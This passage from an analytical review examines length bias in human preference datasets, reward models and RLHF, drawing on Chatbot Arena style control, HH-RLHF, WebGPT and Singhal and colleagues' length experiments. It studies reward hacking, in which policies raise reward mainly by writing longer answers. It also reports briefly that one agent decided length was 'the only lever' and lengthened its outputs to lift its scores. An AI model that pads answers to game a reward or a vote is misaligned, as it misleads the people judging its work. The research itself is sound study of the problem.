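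In the second round the interval runs from 0.242 to 0.559, which does exclude zero. The four coefficients add up to similar totals in the two rounds (0.68 and 0.73), even though the weight shifts from bold type to length. The 795 votes in one fit and 1,096 in the other are probably enough to show that voters like long, formatted answers, but not enough to separate the effect of each feature. Chatbot Arena has far more votes. The columns are also not strictly comparable, because the standard deviation of length depends on which models compete.

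Style control raised the DeepSeek-trained model's first-round score by 91 points and lowered that of NVIDIA's version by 88. It also shrank the gap between the best and worst of the agents' models from 365 points to 208. Models that wrote longer answers still tended to rank higher, and the rank correlation between a model's median answer length and its score fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. Either the better models also wrote longer answers, or one coefficient was not enough to remove the effect of length.

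Before the second round, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three days to improve it. The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Without style control, its deficit to NVIDIA's version narrowed from 386 points to 81, a gain of 305. With style control, the gain was 172 points. By this measure, style accounted for a little under half of the improvement, although the model's median progress on benchmarks was only 4 percentage points.

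The other 172 points could come from more complete answers, since 61 tokens is very little for many requests, or from an effect of length that the regression did not capture. Two other models did well without longer answers. The one trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with style control while its answer length barely changed, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra stayed level with NVIDIA's version while its median length fell from 519 tokens to 305.

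NVIDIA's version and the Astra-trained model are roughly level only after the adjustment for style. In an extra round of voting between the two, people chose NVIDIA's version 39 times and the Astra-trained model 18 times, with 8 votes for neither. The style-controlled scores, which include the votes from that round that did not involve web search, still put them at 1,054 and 1,061. The unadjusted score, where NVIDIA's version led by 93 points, is the better guide to which assistant people will pick.

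The agents received the votes with no comment on what they showed. One concluded that length was "the only lever" and rewrote its system prompt and training answers to produce longer responses. Another used a reward model to select prompts and versions of its own model. By the agent's own measurement, the reward model agreed with the votes about as well as answer length did.

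## What the collections share: a preference for length or for fuller content

Longer answers win somewhat more often than shorter ones in all five kinds of data, except in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the chosen reply tends to be shorter. The collections are not entirely independent and their figures do not measure entirely the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a common human tendency than it would otherwise be. Even a tendency common to all of them could be a preference for what the extra words contain rather than for length itself.

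### The collections side by side

The table shows how often the longer answer won in each collection. An asterisk marks the figures that are reasonable to compare with each other.

| Collection | Who judged | Who wrote the answers | Guidance that bears on length | Longer answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries of Reddit posts | About 80 trained contractors | OpenAI models | Concision is fifth of six qualities | 54–57%* |
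| HH-RLHF, first helpful batch | Crowdworkers | One Anthropic model | Comprehensiveness is part of helpfulness | 58.9%* |
| HH-RLHF, both parts | Crowdworkers | Related Anthropic models | As above for helpfulness; only harm matters in red-teaming | 52.4% |
| SHP | Reddit voters | Reddit users | None | 62.3% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Raters from Scale AI and Translated | 17 models | Prefer the shorter answer in a tie | 51–62% (estimate) |
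| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | Many companies' models | None | About 55%* (estimate) |

The marked figures, all between 54% and 59%, describe individual people's choices between two answers from the same model or, for Chatbot Arena, from equally strong models. The other figures are harder to compare because they were produced differently. SHP's labels combine many votes. HelpSteer3-Preference combines several ratings of each pair, and its pairs can come from models of unequal strength. The overall HH-RLHF figure averages two parts with opposite tendencies.

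Raters may have valued length differently across the collections even though the percentages are similar. The lengths of HH-RLHF replies vary about five times as much as those of OpenAI's summaries, so an extra word probably mattered less in HH-RLHF. The Chatbot Arena estimate also controls for formatting, unlike the other two.

### Studies that cover several datasets

Applying one method to many datasets avoids some of these problems. Liu and colleagues plotted the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in each part of a large training mixture and found that chosen answers were longer on average in SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. They do not list HH-RLHF among these, although they used only its helpful part, where Chehbouni and colleagues found a difference of about eight tokens between the average lengths. A gap that small is easy to miss in a histogram, especially if the lengths include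 the earlier conversation.

In all four datasets, the shortest group contained more rejected answers than chosen ones. People may therefore agree more about rejecting very short answers than about rewarding very long ones. OpenAI's raters showed the same pattern with summaries.

HH-RLHF's weak tendency toward longer answers also appears in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, which reports a median length of 739 characters for chosen texts and 716 for rejected ones. The paper concludes that length alone cannot effectively distinguish the two.

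Across the whole mixture, Liu and colleagues found that the chosen answer was longer about 60% of the time. This figure partly reflects GPT-4's judgments rather than people's. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, supplies about 43% of the pairs they list, while HH-RLHF, SHP and HelpSteer together supply about 31%.

The broadest survey, by Hu and colleagues, compared answer lengths in 14 popular preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer. They described this as a length bias in human preference labelling, but people made the choices in only a few of the datasets. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites the survey, along with other work, as evidence that annotators tend to choose longer answers across several ways of collecting preferences.

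| What the labels reflect | Datasets |
|---|---|
| People's choices or ratings | SHP, WebGPT, HelpSteer, Chatbot Arena |
| GPT-4 answers put in place of the chosen ones | AnthropicHH |
| A contrast between human and ChatGPT answers | HC3 |
| Judgements by a language model or reward model | Two versions of UltraFeedback, Policy1.4b, Prometheus2, ElixLatent |
| A mixture of other datasets | Preference 700K, PreMix, Combined |

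AnthropicHH is the most misleading entry, because its name suggests Anthropic's original data. Its makers replaced the chosen replies with ones written by GPT-4, so a difference in length mainly shows that GPT-4 writes longer replies than Anthropic's early models did. The difference is not evidence of what Anthropic's workers preferred.

The mixtures may also count the same choices again. Preference 700K is about the size of the mixture Liu and colleagues used, which contains SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Only four of the 14 datasets are therefore separate collections of human judgements. They still support a common tendency, but much less strongly than 14 separate collections would.

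### Preferences that differ between datasets

Movva and colleagues asked what else people prefer once length is taken into account. They studied seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, Reddit votes from SHP-2, PKU-SafeRLHF, the mix of preference data for the open model Tulu 3, and two collections of conversations about values, PRISM and Community Alignment. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems.

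For each dataset, their sparse autoencoder found up to 32 ways in which paired answers differed. They then tested each feature in a separate regression:

log-odds that A wins = α + β × feature + γ × (words in A − words in B)

The coefficient β describes how the feature relates to winning when the difference in word count is held constant. Movva and colleagues do not report γ. They write that features resembling length appear without the control for word count, but they do not publish those results. They therefore assume that length matters in these datasets, and their published results cannot show that it matters equally in all of them.

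The study found that people in different collections want different things. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasizes harms helps an answer on Reddit but hurts it in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's visitors like an informal tone, while PRISM's participants dislike it more than any other feature the study compared across datasets. Only two preferences were consistent, for direct answers that stay on topic and for structured formatting over plain paragraphs.

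Refusals are usually short, so they could make longer answers win on Chatbot Arena and lose in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, even if nobody cared about length. At equal word counts, refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate on Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers the win rate by 14 points. LMSYS's style control has no term for refusals, so its length coefficient may include some of the penalty for refusing.

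Movva and colleagues also found features that describe how detailed an answer is. The table shows how these features changed the win rate with the difference in word count held constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Verbose and detailed | +2 |
| HH-RLHF | Terse, with no elaboration | −1 |
| Chatbot Arena | Terse | +5 |
| Chatbot Arena | Structured detail with examples | +3 |
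| PRISM | Several informative sentences, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 |
| PRISM | Only "yes" | −32 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Verbose, reflective essay | +10 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Brief, with no explanation | −28 |

In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, once an answer's word count is known, describing it as detailed or terse adds little to predicting whether people prefer it. Only 7 of Chatbot Arena's 22 features had a statistically significant effect. In PRISM and PKU-SafeRLHF, however, very brief answers did much worse than their word counts would predict.

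One explanation is that people reject brief answers because they lack substance. But the regression gives every extra word the same weight. If going from 1 word to 50 matters far more than going from 200 to 250, the "brief" features will reflect an effect of length that the control misses.

Annotators within a single dataset also differ. In Community Alignment, annotators chose answers with lists far more often than answers in paragraphs, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. The preference also varied with age, education and gender. Annotators could disagree about length in a similar way without the dataset's average showing it, but Movva and colleagues did not estimate length preferences for individual annotators.

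### How independent the collections are

The opening section gave four conditions for independence: different raters, instructions, prompts and answer writers. The collections best meet the condition on instructions. NVIDIA and OpenAI asked raters to give some weight to brevity, Anthropic's guidance favoured comprehensiveness, and Reddit voters and Chatbot Arena visitors had no instructions. Longer answers won more often in all these collections, so a single set of instructions cannot be the cause.

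Some raters may have worked on more than one of these datasets, or learned from earlier jobs what clients reward. OpenAI and Anthropic both recruited through Upwork, and Scale AI supplied raters to both OpenAI and NVIDIA. Reddit voters are the clearest exception, because nobody hired them to judge answers.

The datasets' prompts overlap little. OpenAI's summaries and SHP both start from Reddit posts, but summarizing a post and replying to it are different tasks. NVIDIA took many of its prompts from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and Chatbot Arena's visitors write their own. This range of tasks makes a shared preference for length or fuller content more convincing, but it also makes the size of the preference harder to compare across datasets.

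SHP's answers differ most from those in the other collections because people wrote them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* calls SHP complementary to HH-RLHF for this reason. Longer answers win in SHP too, so the tendency cannot come only from the way language models write. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference and Chatbot Arena are less independent because both sets come from recent chatbots, many of which were probably trained on comparisons that already favoured length.

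The source of the answers can change which preferences a dataset shows, even when the instructions stay the same. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants identical instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and Movva and colleagues found that these answers differed in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values. Those answers differed more in topic and less in style, and none of the features the study found there describes length. If paired answers are about equally long, raters' choices cannot reveal even a strong preference for length.

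In HH-RLHF, too, the answers gave raters limited opportunity to show a preference. Shen and colleagues' comparison of preference datasets found that its paired replies are unusually similar, so its weak length preference may reflect the replies as much as the raters.

The collections are independent enough to support a modest common tendency to choose longer answers when people judge helpfulness or quality, but they do not show that this tendency is equally strong everywhere. Because the preference reverses for harmlessness, a general liking for long text is unlikely to explain all of the results, unless the workers were just clicking on the longer reply.

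### Why the labels alone cannot separate length from content

Liu and colleagues explain mathematically why it is hard to tell what raters are rewarding. They assume that a choice depends on two things. One is how well an answer meets the request, S. The other is A, a feature such as length or bold type that one can see without knowing the request. In simplified form, with S and A standing for differences between the two answers,

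log-odds of winning = βₛ × S + βₐ × A

If βₐ is zero, raters care only about how well the answer meets the request. But if S and A always rise together, we cannot tell from the labels whether βₐ is zero.

Suppose each useful fact in an answer takes 20 words. Raters who add 0.4 to the log-odds of preferring an answer for each fact, and nothing for length, make the same choices as raters who add 0.02 for each word and ignore the facts. More data of the same kind would not show which preference the raters have.

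Length and content are not perfectly correlated in real answers, so a regression with a good measure of content can partly separate their effects. Most of the studies described so far lack such a measure. The alternative is to create answers in which length and content vary independently, for example by adding words that carry no information.

Some of the preference for longer answers is probably justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, which aims to remove length bias, leaves open whether human preferences should be entirely unrelated to length. People often like detailed answers, and some prompts ask for them.

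*Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues, examined two corrections for length bias in reward models. One balances length in the training data, and the other separates length from the rest of the reward. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they also made reward models less accurate at predicting preferences and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer.

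### Tests with an LLM judge

Hu and colleagues created answers whose length and content vary separately, but their main experiments used an LLM judge. They had GPT-4 answer each of 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark in several ways, then compare each version with its ordinary answer to the same prompt. A version no better or worse than the ordinary answer would win 50% of the time.

GPT-4 does not always prefer longer answers. A version that repeated the ordinary answer three times in a row had a win rate below 50%. Another version, full of broad and unrelated details, did substantially worse than the ordinary answer.

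When Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to cover every relevant aspect thoroughly, its detailed answers won 65.8% of comparisons, while answers restricted to the most important points won 16.0%. In a separate study, human raters also ranked the detailed answers above the concise ones.

They also asked GPT-4 for answers within set length ranges. They estimated information mass using a form of entropy, a measure that is higher when a text is more varied and less repetitive. The ordinary answers averaged 364 words and had an information mass of 0.569.

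| Requested words | Average words | Information mass | Win rate against ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The win rate rose with answer length up to about 700 words, then fell slightly. Information mass grew more and more slowly, much as the win rate did before it fell. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information. They suggest that the longest answers did worse because they were less consistent.

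The conclusion is plausible for GPT-4, but the experiments do not establish it. Pasting an answer three times creates an obvious defect, and GPT-4 may have penalized the repetition. Ordinary padding is subtler and might include a restated question, a polite introduction and a closing summary. The version with unrelated details is closer to ordinary padding, but Hu and colleagues deliberately made it irrelevant as well as long. Entropy also does not measure whether a fact is useful.

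In one example from Hu and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words to a much shorter one, while human raters preferred the shorter one. Hu and colleagues describe the longer answer as redundant and consider so much text unnecessary for such a simple question.

They also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten popular reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. For nine of them, the drop from ordinary to concise was larger than the rise from ordinary to detailed. This fits the pattern in which people dislike very short answers more than they like very long ones. But the answers differed in content as well as length, so the scores do not show whether the reward models learned to reward length or content.

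### Tests with people

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested people directly. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 questions that require no specialist knowledge. Some answers were correct, while others contained minor factual errors, major factual errors or language mistakes typical of English learners. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. The researchers checked the answers and edited those that did not follow the plan.

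In one answer with major errors, GPT-4 recommends dealing with stress by drinking 10 cups of coffee a day, watching Netflix for at least five hours and practising "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The correct answer recommends exercise, a healthy diet, sleep and support from other people.

Wu and Aji paired each of the 12 answers with every other answer to the same question, in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons. They recruited 377 American workers on Mechanical Turk, who had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty people they call experts, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the comparisons. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, were the LLM judges. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings on the same scale as Chatbot Arena's scores.

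| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |

Every group of judges rated the longer version of each kind of answer above the shorter one. Crowdworkers even rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which implies that the long answer would win about 58% of the time. Experts rated the short correct answers higher, and their ratings imply that the long answer would win only about 31% of the time.

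The two groups weighed length and errors differently. Among crowdworkers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while introducing several major errors into a long answer lowered its rating by only 66. Among experts, halving the length lowered the rating by 133 points and the errors lowered it by 270. Experts therefore disliked the shorter answers too, but they cared much more about accuracy. The expert ratings are uncertain, because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons, and chance alone could easily shift a rating by 60 points.

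Wu and Aji interpret the results as a bias towards longer text. But the shorter answers also contained less, so a judge who preferred the longer ones may have wanted more suggestions. Crowdworkers who preferred long, wrong answers may have been impressed by the length, or they may have valued the extra advice without noticing that it was false. Wu and Aji found that people generally did not check facts unless an error was glaring.

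A further experiment somewhat supports the idea that workers missed the errors. Wu and Aji asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 much better at judging factual accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' judgements. If the workers had noticed the errors but given them too little weight, a separate question about accuracy should have helped.

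The study also gives a strong reason not to substitute an LLM judge for people. Wu and Aji measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1, but only 0.11 between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers and 0.09 between GPT-4 and the experts. However, agreement between the crowdworkers and the experts was also low, at 0.08.

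An LLM judge may also have acquired its preferences from human comparisons. Hu and colleagues attribute the length bias of language models to RLHF. If so, GPT-4's preference for detailed answers partly reflects earlier human choices and adds little independent evidence. A model also does not tire or skim, so it may detect repetition that a hurried rater misses, or fail to penalize long answers that a reader would find tedious.

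Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, in which people choose between an answer and a padded version of it. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* judged lengthened documents, but those may have contained additional analysis. Researchers could add restatements and empty introductions to short answers, have other people confirm that the additions contain nothing new, and show each rater only one pair per prompt. If raters chose the padded version more than half the time, they would be rewarding length itself.

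## How much of the reward gain in RLHF is length

Preference labels alone don't show whether raters preferred longer answers for their length or for what the extra words contained, but researchers can measure how a model's answers change when training raises its reward.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain in RLHF comes from length in *A Long Way to Go*, which they posted in October 2023 and revised in July 2024. Longer answers accounted for most of the gain in reward on two of three datasets. The experiments are much weaker evidence about the gain in quality, but other researchers still cite the paper for a sweeping conclusion. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), for example, cites it as evidence that length explains most of the apparent gain from RLHF in chatbots.

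### Three datasets

Singhal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each dataset and then ran PPO with it. All the models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's language model LLaMA.

| Dataset | What the label reflects | Pairs | Mean answer length | Longer answer preferred | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Choices by hired raters | 19,600 | 169 tokens | 55.7% | 61.5% |
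| Stack | Votes on Stack Exchange | 100,000 | 236 tokens | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD | The instructions given to the model that wrote the answers | 40,000 | 45 tokens | 63.1% | 80% |

The WebGPT comparisons come from an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). Nearly all the questions came from the subreddit "Explain Like I'm Five". The researchers hired 56 people through Upwork and the annotation company Surge AI, and five of them produced about half the data. A comparison took about ten minutes.

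Raters were instructed to look first for claims unsupported by a reliable reference or common knowledge, then to consider whether the answer addressed the core question, whether it had additional helpful information, whether it was coherent, and finally whether it included irrelevant information. Raters therefore had more reason to reward a useful addition than to penalize a useless one. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time, which is 23 points above chance, and always picking the longer answer achieves about a quarter of that gain. The fraction is close to the one for OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts.

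The labels in Stack come from votes. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, probably the version Singhal and colleagues used, matches a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one and takes at most ten pairs per question. Hugging Face lists no step like SHP's timing rule, so early answers may have had an advantage.

In *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), LLaMA answered each prompt twice, once with a short note asking for a helpful response and once with a note asking for an unhelpful one. The answer written under the "helpful" note automatically became the chosen one, and no person chose between the two. The 63.1% therefore describes how LLaMA writes when a prompt asks for helpfulness, not what people prefer.

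### Splitting the gain by length

PPO made answers longer on all three datasets, and reward rose on all three. To separate the two changes, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin they subtracted the average reward of the SFT model's answers from that of the PPO model's answers. The non-length reward gain is the weighted average of these differences:

non-length reward gain = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × (PPO reward in the bin − SFT reward in the bin)

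An invented example with only two bins, short and long, shows how this works.

| Model | Share of long answers | Reward for short answers | Reward for long answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| PPO | 80% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Average reward rises by 0.7, but by only 0.1 within each length bin. That 0.1 is the non-length reward gain, 14% of the total. The other 0.6 comes from the model writing long answers more often.

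The table gives the real figures, measured with the usual KL penalty (β = 0.04) except in the last row.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share with a larger penalty (β = 0.12) | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

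When answers of similar length were compared before and after training, almost none of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, about a quarter remained on RLCD, and about half remained on Stack.

The 2% for WebGPT is the least reliable of these shares. The SFT model's answers averaged 100 tokens and the PPO model's 230, so few bins contained answers from both models to compare. Those bins held the SFT model's longest answers and the PPO model's shortest. These are unusual answers, probably to different kinds of questions, since each bin pools answers to many prompts.

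Singhal and colleagues added the run with the larger penalty for this reason. It kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens, which gives much more overlap, and the non-length share rose to 15%. But the total reward gain in that run was only 0.20, of which 0.03 was not associated with length. An error of 0.02 in the 0.03 would put the share between 5% and 25%. Most of the gain on WebGPT was still associated with length, but it is too strong to say that almost all of it was.

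The share of the reward gain on Stack that is not due to length may be overstated. The SFT model's answers on Stack were already close to the maximum length, so PPO had little room to gain reward by adding words. With a higher limit, length might have contributed more.

The weight given to each bin also affects the estimated gain when the improvement differs between bins, as it did in the real data. Suppose that in the invented example PPO had raised the reward for long answers by 0.3 and left the reward for short ones unchanged. Each bin holds half of the two models' combined answers, so the non-length reward gain would be 0.15. If the bins were weighted by the PPO model's own answers, 80% of which are long, the gain would be 0.24.

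Binning answers by length also attributes to length any reward gain from other changes that accompany it. In one RLCD prompt, a user who wants to make Italian ice asks whether an ice shaver is necessary. The SFT model recommends one and explains that it makes fine shavings instead of chunks. The PPO model also suggests a blender or food processor for people who do not own a shaver. If the reward model scored the second answer higher because of that suggestion, the calculation would still attribute the difference to length, because the suggestion moved the answer into a longer bin.

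A longer answer can also be more correct. When asked which of four mixtures a magnet could separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO on WebGPT, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then continued for more than 100 words. Some of what it added was wrong, including a claim that magnetic force between the two metals would push them apart.

### A reward for length alone

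The most striking experiment in *A Long Way to Go* removes the learned reward model altogether. Singhal and colleagues replaced its score with

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

and left the rest of PPO unchanged, including the KL penalty. The target for WebGPT was 156 tokens. An answer of that length earns 1, while answers of 78 and 234 tokens both earn 0.5, whatever they contain.

They compared the results with ordinary PPO and with sampling eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest. An LLM judge chose between each method's answers and ordinary SFT answers to 500 prompts per dataset. The table shows the win rates, with mean lengths in tokens in parentheses.

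| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same, without the KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Against the SFT model, the length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models. With 500 comparisons, a win rate can easily be off by four points, so the differences of one or two points between the first two rows could be due to chance.

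Length-only training and ordinary PPO had similar win rates over the SFT model, but when the judge compared the two directly, the length-only model won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD and only 43% on Stack. On Stack, the PPO model evidently learned something useful from the learned reward model that it could not have learned from a length-only reward. Stack also has the largest share of reward gain not explained by length.

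The lengths in the table do not fit well with the view that the gain from RLHF is simply length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* takes this view, describing an apparent quality gain that is mostly a gain in length instead of content. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers were just 18 tokens longer than the SFT model's and about half as long as the ordinary PPO model's, yet its win rate was nearly as high as ordinary PPO's. The longest of eight SFT answers were longer still, at 141 tokens, but did no better than ordinary SFT answers. On RLCD, too, the length-only model easily outperformed the longer answers picked from the SFT model.

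So the length-only reward must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. The easiest ways to fill space, such as repeating a sentence, are very unlikely under the SFT model and therefore incur a large penalty. Adding relevant description incurs a smaller one, so PPO may have led the model to do that instead. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became longer and won less often, which fits this explanation.

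The length-only result may have another explanation. Nakano and colleagues note that reinforcement learning makes a model's output less varied, and less random output may be more coherent under almost any reward. Running PPO with a reward unrelated to the answer would test this. If the resulting model also won 56% of comparisons, the length-only result would be weak evidence about the effect of length.

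### What the reward models learned

WebGPT has the weakest length preference of the three datasets, but its reward model depended on length the most. So the strength of the length preference in the labels does not determine how much a reward model relies on length.

A rough calculation shows how much the reward models exaggerate the raters' preference for length. On WebGPT, the length rule beats chance by 5.7 points and the reward model by 11.5. If the reward model had learned exactly the raters' preference for length, the correlation between reward and length should be close to the ratio of these margins, about 0.50. The reasoning is the same as for Shen and colleagues' reward model trained on HH-RLHF. The measured correlation was 0.72. For Stack, the expected correlation is 0.48 and the measured one 0.55, a much smaller difference.

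One reason may be that WebGPT's raters used information that the reward model lacked. Their first concern was whether references supported an answer's claims. The 7B models in *A Long Way to Go* did not search the web, and their sample answers contain no citations. With no references to evaluate, a reward model's scores for such answers may depend on other features, of which length is the easiest to detect.

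Singhal and colleagues recorded how far each reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in individual training pairs during five passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed small, which suggests that the reward model had learned little from them. Where the difference was large, the reward model tended to favor the longer answer, whether or not raters had chosen it.

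The confident errors rule out the more innocent explanation that the reward models were scoring answers for completeness. A model that did so might score longer answers higher on average, but when the longer answer was worse, it should score the shorter one higher or at least show less confidence. These reward models often did neither. They had learned to favor longer answers, a rule that was right slightly more often than not, and they applied it confidently even when it was wrong.

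If the labels' preference for longer answers causes the problem, removing it should help. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until, for example, the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. In another experiment, they kept all the pairs and added new ones in which an answer to the right question beats an answer to a different question, so that the reward model could learn to score relevance. Each table cell shows the reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between reward and length.

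| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Some loss was to be expected, because balancing leaves fewer pairs to learn from. If longer answers were still usually preferred in the test pairs, a reward model that ignores length also loses an easy way to predict correctly. Even so, accuracy this close to chance suggests that the reward model had learned almost nothing besides length.

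Stack's balanced reward model still predicted 61.9% of labels without favouring length. PPO with this reward model produced shorter answers than the SFT model did, and those answers won 57% of comparisons against the much longer ones from ordinary PPO. On this dataset, the preference for length had apparently kept the model from learning something more valuable.

On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation. Length no longer helped predict the balanced labels, so the reward model was probably responding to something that usually comes with length. For example, answers written under the "helpful" note may contain more specific suggestions, and so may LLaMA's longer answers in general. PPO with the balanced reward model produced shorter answers (82 tokens instead of 94), which won 44% of the time against those from ordinary PPO.

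Adding mismatched answers lowered the correlation between length and reward on all three datasets without reducing accuracy, but it did not reliably shorten PPO's answers. On RLCD, they grew to 112 tokens, longer than with the original reward model. PPO can still increase its reward by writing more when the correlation is weaker, because the correlation doesn't measure how much the reward rises with each extra word.

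Changes to PPO itself helped less. Singhal and colleagues tried penalizing length, excluding long answers from training, rescaling the rewards and raising the KL penalty. In several runs, reward did not rise. When training succeeded, the answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and the reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO.

### Reward gain and quality gain

A factor's share of the reward gain equals its share of the quality gain only if the reward model values everything as people do. In the invented example, reward rose by 0.7, with 0.6 from length and 0.1 from everything else. If people value the longer answers only half as much as the reward model does, the real improvement is 0.3 from length and 0.1 from everything else. Factors other than length then account for a quarter of the real improvement, compared with a seventh of the reward gain.

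If people do not value the extra length at all, all of the real improvement comes from something else. But if the 0.1 comes from a habit that the reward model overrates, such as using lists, length could account for all of the real improvement. The same 14% is compatible with either case.

Singhal and colleagues' figures suggest that the reward models overrated PPO's answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, average reward gains of 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 correspond to win rates over the SFT model of about 69%, 71% and 72%. The win rates measured with the LLM judge were 58%, 58% and 63%. Noise in the judge's choices could explain part of the shortfall, and applying the formula to an average gain somewhat overstates the expected win rate. But Nakano and colleagues found a similar problem with human judges in OpenAI's WebGPT project, where scores from a separate reward model predicted human preferences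 well, except after reinforcement learning against a reward model.

In one attempt to restrain PPO, rescaling the rewards on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 and gave up about two fifths of the reward gain. The shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO, so the extra length and reward had brought no improvement that the judge could detect. The same method did worse on the other two datasets, winning 46% against ordinary PPO on Stack and 41% on RLCD, so one cannot assume that the reward lost by shortening answers is always worthless.

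Reward gains that do not come from length can also fail to improve answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on human comparisons and had people judge the results at several stages. Reward kept rising, but the win rate peaked after 40 to 80 steps and then fell. The average answer shrank from 683 characters after 40 steps to 496 after 200, so the later gain in reward cannot have come from longer answers.

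### A judge that also favours length

The judge in *A Long Way to Go* also comes from AlpacaFarm. Dubois and colleagues built it to imitate crowdworkers, using several OpenAI models, including GPT-4, with a range of prompts. It agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, almost as often as another crowdworker did (66%). It also chose the longer of two answers about as often as crowdworkers did (64% of the time, compared with 62%).

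Such a judge can help predict which answers people will pick, but it cannot show whether they are right to pick them. If a reward model and a judge both favour long answers, a model that learns to pad its answers will gain reward and then win comparisons, and the wins will look like confirmation of the reward gain. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge the risk and rely more on their other measures.

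The longest-of-eight test gives some reassurance that the judge does not simply pick the longer text. A judge that did so would have strongly favoured the longest answers, but they won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. The SFT model for both datasets came from AlpacaFarm, so the judge's 64% preference for longer answers evidently does not carry over to every set of prompts. However, the longest of eight answers may often ramble, and the judge could have marked it down for that while still favouring length in better-written answers.

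### Human judges and newer models

WebGPT is the only one of the three datasets with hired human raters, but it also has the least overlap in length and the least accurate reward model. The figure most often taken to describe human feedback is therefore the least reliable of the three. Singhal and colleagues also did not have people judge the answers their models generated.

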